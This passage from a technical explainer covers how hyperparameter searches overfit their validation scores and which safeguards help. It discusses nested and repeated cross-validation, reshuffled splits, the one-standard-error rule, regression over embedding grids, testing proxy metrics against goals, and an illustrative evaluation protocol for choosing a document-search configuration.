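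Scoring the winner again on unused cases corrects the reported number, but it doesn't improve the choice.

With little data, setting aside a large test set is costly. Nested cross-validation lets every case serve for testing once:

1. Divide the data into, say, ten parts and set one aside.
2. Run the whole search on the other nine parts, splitting them again to compare configurations.
3. Train the winner on all nine parts and score it on the one set aside.
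4. Repeat this for each of the ten parts and average the ten scores.
5. Run the search once more on all the data to get the final configuration.

Sauer and colleagues compared 60 configurations using ten outer and two inner parts, so steps 1 to 4 took 10 × 60 × 2 = 1,200 training runs, plus ten for the winning configurations. Ordinary tenfold cross-validation of the same 60 configurations takes 600 runs. The ten searches may also pick different configurations, so the average score describes the search procedure better than it describes the configuration the developer ends up with.

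Sauer and colleagues compared ways of scoring tuned models on records of 1,449 phases of palliative care, using decision trees to predict the daily cost. They tuned on up to half of the records, treated the other half as new data, and repeated this with 50 random splits. Scores computed on the training data were far too high. In the worst case, they typically overstated the share of variance explained by 0.25. Ordinary cross-validation showed little extra bias from tuning, and nested cross-validation tended to give lower scores. This was a weak test, because none of the models predicted costs well and related records could end up on both sides of a split. They still recommend nested cross-validation or a permanent test set, because nobody can know beforehand that ordinary cross-validation will be good enough.

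The safeguard takes much less computation for many embedding scores. Word2vec doesn't learn from triplets or word pairs, so a developer can train each configuration once and divide only the test cases. Levy and colleagues did this by splitting each test in half.

Lévesque (2018), as summarised by Schneider and colleagues, tuned a type of classifier on 118 datasets and tested setting aside an extra selection set to choose among the leading configurations. This led to worse results on new data, because it left less data for the search. Choosing by the smoothed predictions of a Bayesian optimisation model, instead of by the raw scores, could improve the results and needed no extra data.

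### More splits, new splits and early stopping

Scoring each configuration on several splits reduces the noise directly. In Schneider and colleagues' analysis, the reductions relative to a single split were:

| Method | Training runs per configuration | Odds of overtuning | Share of gain lost when it occurred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five random splits | 5 | 23% lower | 27% smaller |
| Five-fold cross-validation | 5 | 25% lower | 27% smaller |
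| Five-fold cross-validation, repeated five times | 25 | 38% lower | 39% smaller |

Another safeguard, which takes less compute, is to score each configuration on a single split but draw a new split for each one. *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (Nagler, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) shows that with large samples, this multiplies the correlation between two configurations' errors by the share of data used for scoring. If that share is the usual 20 percent, a correlation of 0.6 falls to 0.12.

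Using a new split for each configuration can keep one unlucky split from misleading the search. Similar configurations share more of their errors than dissimilar ones do, so a fixed split can make a whole group of good configurations score badly, and the search then picks from a worse group. With new splits, at least one of the good configurations will probably get a favourable score. In Nagler and colleagues' simulations, reshuffling helped when the true scores differed little and the errors were not too strongly correlated. When the errors were strongly correlated, a fixed split shifted all the scores by nearly the same amount, which left the ranking mostly intact, and reshuffling only added noise.

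In real searches scored by ROC AUC, a reshuffled single split did about as well as five-fold cross-validation and used a fifth as many training runs. Reshuffling made little difference to cross-validation, which already uses every case for scoring. With log loss and small samples, reshuffling usually made the results worse.

Schneider and colleagues analyzed the same experiments and found equally mixed results. Across all conditions, reshuffling raised the odds of overtuning by about 4 percent. With a single split and ROC AUC, it lowered them by 23 percent and made the losses 24 percent smaller. The final configurations were better in that case, but their selection scores were inflated by a further 0.055, so a developer who reshuffles has even more reason to test the chosen configuration on separate data.

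Reshuffling is little help to someone who scores word vectors on triplets, because they can score every configuration on all the triplets. It could help if each score requires training a classifier on a few hundred labelled documents.

Stopping the search early is another option. Makarova and colleagues proposed a rule for Bayesian optimisation that compares the improvement still expected with the noise in the cross-validation scores. When Schneider and colleagues applied it to searches of up to 250 configurations, losses from overtuning were about 24 percent smaller. They consider this a small benefit, since cross-validation had already made overtuning mild in these searches. Stopping early can also prevent the search from finding a truly better configuration.

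### Preferring a simpler configuration

The one-standard-error rule accepts a slightly lower score in return for a simpler model. It selects the simplest model whose cross-validation error is close to the lowest, usually within one standard error (Chen and Yang, 2021, *The One Standard Error Rule for Model Selection*).

Chiu and colleagues' results for nine context windows show how the rule could help with embeddings. A window of 25 had the highest WordSim-353 score, 0.700. With 353 word pairs, the standard error of such a correlation is about 0.03, so a window of 5, which scored 0.673, is within one standard error of the best. A developer who counts narrow windows as simpler, because they give fewer training pairs, could choose 5 and get a chunking score of 0.9052 instead of 0.8694.

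That gain is a coincidence. The rule favours narrow windows because they take less computation, and the tagging tasks happened to need them. For a task that needs wide windows, the same rule could do harm. The rule is easier to justify for vector length, because shorter vectors also save storage. It can't be applied to a setting such as the negative-sampling exponent, where no value is simpler than another.

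### Using the whole grid instead of one winner

A grid search produces hundreds of scores, and keeping only the best one ignores what the others show about each setting. McKinney-Bock and Bedrick (2019), in *Classification of Semantic Paraphasias*, used all the scores. They wanted to automate the scoring of a naming test for people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The person names a picture, and a clinician decides whether a wrong answer is related in meaning to the correct one, as "apple" is to "banana". The program makes this decision from the cosine between the two words' embeddings. They scored it by ROC AUC on responses from 152 sessions with 99 people.

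The grid covered two word2vec methods (skip-gram and CBOW), four vector lengths, nine window sizes and ten minimum word frequencies. It also varied whether to remove common words such as "the" and whether to reduce words to their stems, so that "cats" becomes "cat". That makes 2 × 4 × 9 × 10 × 2 × 2 = 2,880 models.

McKinney-Bock and Bedrick then fitted a beta regression, which suits scores between 0 and 1 whose spread varies. It treats each score as a draw from a beta distribution with mean μ and precision φ:

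log(μ / (1 − μ)) = β₀ + Σ βᵢxᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

variance = μ(1 − μ) / (1 + φ)

The x's are the settings. Each βᵢ is the effect of one setting, and each βᵢⱼ measures how much one setting changes the effect of another. A second equation of the same kind predicts φ. Because there are 2,880 scores and only 22 coefficients for the mean, a single lucky training run has almost no influence on the estimated coefficients.

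Leaving aside smaller interactions, wider windows helped CBOW (a coefficient of +0.027) but hurt skip-gram, where an interaction of −0.080 brought the effect to −0.053. Stemming also helped CBOW and hurt skip-gram. A high minimum frequency did the most harm, because it removed some of the test's 175 target words from the vocabulary. The recommendation for both methods was to keep words that occur at least 100 times, remove common words and use 750-dimensional vectors. For skip-gram, it was also to leave the text unstemmed and use a window of one word.

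Skip-gram did better on average, but the best model was a CBOW model with a window of one word, for which the regression would have predicted a poor result. The regression assumed a straight-line effect of window size, so it couldn't represent a method that does well with both very wide windows and the narrowest one. The CBOW result was probably not luck, because CBOW did well with a window of one across all the other settings, and again on SimLex-999. McKinney-Bock and Bedrick noticed the pattern by plotting the scores, but had no explanation for it. A developer who relies on a regression should also check the raw scores for patterns it misses.

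The regression can't remove errors that all the models share, and all of them were scored against the same responses. But it made two tests easier to compare. Across the grid, the naming scores and the SimLex-999 scores had a correlation of only 0.41, but in both regressions long vectors scored better, as did narrow windows for skip-gram. Stemming for CBOW raised the naming score but lowered the SimLex score. The two best numerical values, 750 and 100, were at the edge of the grid, so longer vectors or rarer words might have done better.

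### Checking the proxy against the goal

To learn whether the proxy follows the goal, which none of these measures reveals, a developer has to measure both on some configurations. Leszczynski, May and colleagues (2020) did this in *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings*, where the goal was stable predictions. When companies retrain embeddings on new data, the programs that use them may change their predictions for no good reason. Leszczynski and colleagues trained pairs of embeddings on Wikipedia texts collected about a year apart, trained a task model on each, and counted how many predictions differed.

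One study tested all 36 combinations of six vector lengths and six precisions (the number of bits that store each number in a vector). Combinations that used more memory generally changed fewer predictions, but the share of changed predictions could differ by over three percentage points between combinations that used the same memory.

Training task models for every combination takes a lot of computation, so five proxies that compare the two embeddings directly were tested. The nearest-neighbour measure is the share of a word's five nearest neighbours that are the same in both embeddings. Semantic displacement rotates one embedding to match the other and averages the remaining distances between vectors. PIP loss compares the dot products of all pairs of word vectors. Eigenspace overlap and eigenspace instability compare the predictions that linear models could make from each embedding, and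 eigenspace instability gives more weight to the directions in which the vectors vary most.

The table gives the results for sentiment analysis with two embedding methods. "Wrong" is the share of cases in which the measure picked the less stable of two combinations. "Gap" is the increase in the share of changed predictions, in percentage points, over the best combination of the same memory size.

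| Measure | CBOW: correlation | Wrong | Gap | GloVe: correlation | Wrong | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.74 | 21% | 0.57 | 0.86 | 14% | 0.43 |
| Eigenspace instability | 0.68 | 23% | 0.65 | 0.84 | 15% | 0.55 |
| Semantic displacement | 0.70 | 24% | 0.37 | 0.34 | 40% | 1.58 |
| Eigenspace overlap | 0.63 | 28% | 0.88 | 0.18 | 46% | 1.58 |
| PIP loss | −0.40 | 64% | 3.63 | −0.06 | 50% | 2.54 |
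| Always the highest precision | | | 0.85 | | | 1.58 |
| Always the lowest precision | | | 3.63 | | | 2.54 |

Comparing a proxy with simple rules, such as always taking the highest or lowest precision, requires no extra training and shows whether the proxy leads to better choices. With CBOW, semantic displacement led to the best choices, although its correlation was only second best. With GloVe, it did no better than always taking the highest precision, so testing a proxy on one embedding method doesn't show that it works on another. PIP loss, which other researchers had proposed for choosing vector lengths, did exactly as badly as always taking the lowest precision.

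The nearest-neighbour measure and eigenspace instability had one advantage, because each has a setting that Leszczynski and colleagues chose using validation data from the same tasks, with CBOW and a third embedding method. The chosen values also worked for GloVe, which they added later. The GloVe results are better evidence than the CBOW results because GloVe wasn't used to choose the settings.

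Measuring the goal for only a few configurations gives an imprecise estimate of its correlation with the proxy. If the two are unrelated, a rank correlation over n configurations has a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.5 for five configurations and 0.33 for ten. A more useful check is to measure configurations that differ widely, including the default and the edges of the grid, and see whether the one with the best proxy score also does well on the goal.

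### Combining several proxies

Averaging several proxies helps if their errors differ. Suppose that each of k proxies equals the goal plus a discrepancy, that all of these have the same variance, and that the discrepancies are independent of the goal but have a correlation of ρ with one another. The correlation between the average proxy and the goal is then

1 / √(1 + (1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k)

A single proxy has a correlation of 0.71 with the goal. Four proxies reach 0.89 if their discrepancies are unrelated, but only 0.74 if the discrepancies are correlated with each other at ρ = 0.8. In the correlated case, adding more proxies would not raise the figure above 0.75.

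Combining proxy scores helps little when they share the same errors, as they often do. Five of the eight word-pair sets in Chiu and colleagues' study scored highest with a window of 20 or wider, so a majority vote would also have chosen a window that is bad for tagging. In Leszczynski and colleagues' experiment, semantic displacement and eigenspace overlap had the same gaps with GloVe on all three tasks in the main results, so adding one to the other would probably have changed few choices. A word-similarity score is better paired with a different kind of test, such as a small tagging task. If the two favour different settings, averaging them hides the conflict, and the developer still has to find out which one follows the goal.

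### A worked protocol for document search

The following protocol is an illustration, and nobody has tested it as a whole. An invented company wants to use a pretrained embedding model to help its staff find answers in 200,000 internal documents. It has 120 machine-hours and 40 staff hours, and embedding the collection takes four hours per configuration.

1. *Grid: 24 configurations.* The company tries three models, four chunk lengths, and queries with and without an instruction. This takes 96 machine-hours. The other 24 pay for six more configurations, exactly enough to add a fifth chunk length if the shortest or longest one wins. Finished models give practically the same vectors every time, so repeated runs with different seeds are unnecessary.

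2. *Proxy test: 2,500 past queries.* For each query, the search log records the document that the person finally opened. The score is the share of queries with that document in the top ten. The company selects on 2,000 queries and keeps 500 for reporting the winner's score. At a score of 70 percent, the standard error on 2,000 queries is one point. If the configurations' errors have a correlation of 0.6, selection inflates the best of 24 equally good scores by about 1.3 points. Using all 2,500 queries for selection would reduce the standard error by only a tenth of a point.

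3. *Pilot: five configurations and 40 questions.* Before running the rest of the grid, staff judge the top three results from five very different configurations. That is 600 results, or about 360 if 40 percent are duplicates, and takes six hours at a minute each. If two configurations differ in success on 30 percent of the questions, the difference between their success rates has a standard error of nearly nine points. The pilot can therefore detect only a gross mismatch. If the proxy's favourite is clearly the worst for the staff, the company should replace the proxy before it spends the remaining machine-hours.

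4. *Finalists: four.* These are the configuration with the best proxy score, the best one with a different model, the best one with a clearly different chunk length, and the default. Three near-copies of the winner would probably share its flaws. Each finalist adds about six hours of judging, and a fifth would exceed the budget.

5. *Blind comparison: 200 new questions.* A program mixes the finalists' top three results in random order and hides where each came from. A judge marks whether each result answers the question. With the same share of duplicates this takes 24 hours, and a second judge spends six more on a quarter of the questions to measure how often judges disagree. The difference between two finalists now has a standard error of about four points.

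6. *Decision rule, fixed in advance.* The default stays unless another finalist beats it by eight points, or two standard errors. If all three challengers are only as good as the default, the chance that at least one passes is no more than about 7 percent. If several pass, the company takes the cheapest to run among those within four points of the best.

Most of the staff time goes to the blind comparison because the log has a flaw that more queries can't fix. People could open only documents that the old search engine showed them, so the proxy favours configurations that find the same documents. The judges can credit useful documents that the old engine never found.
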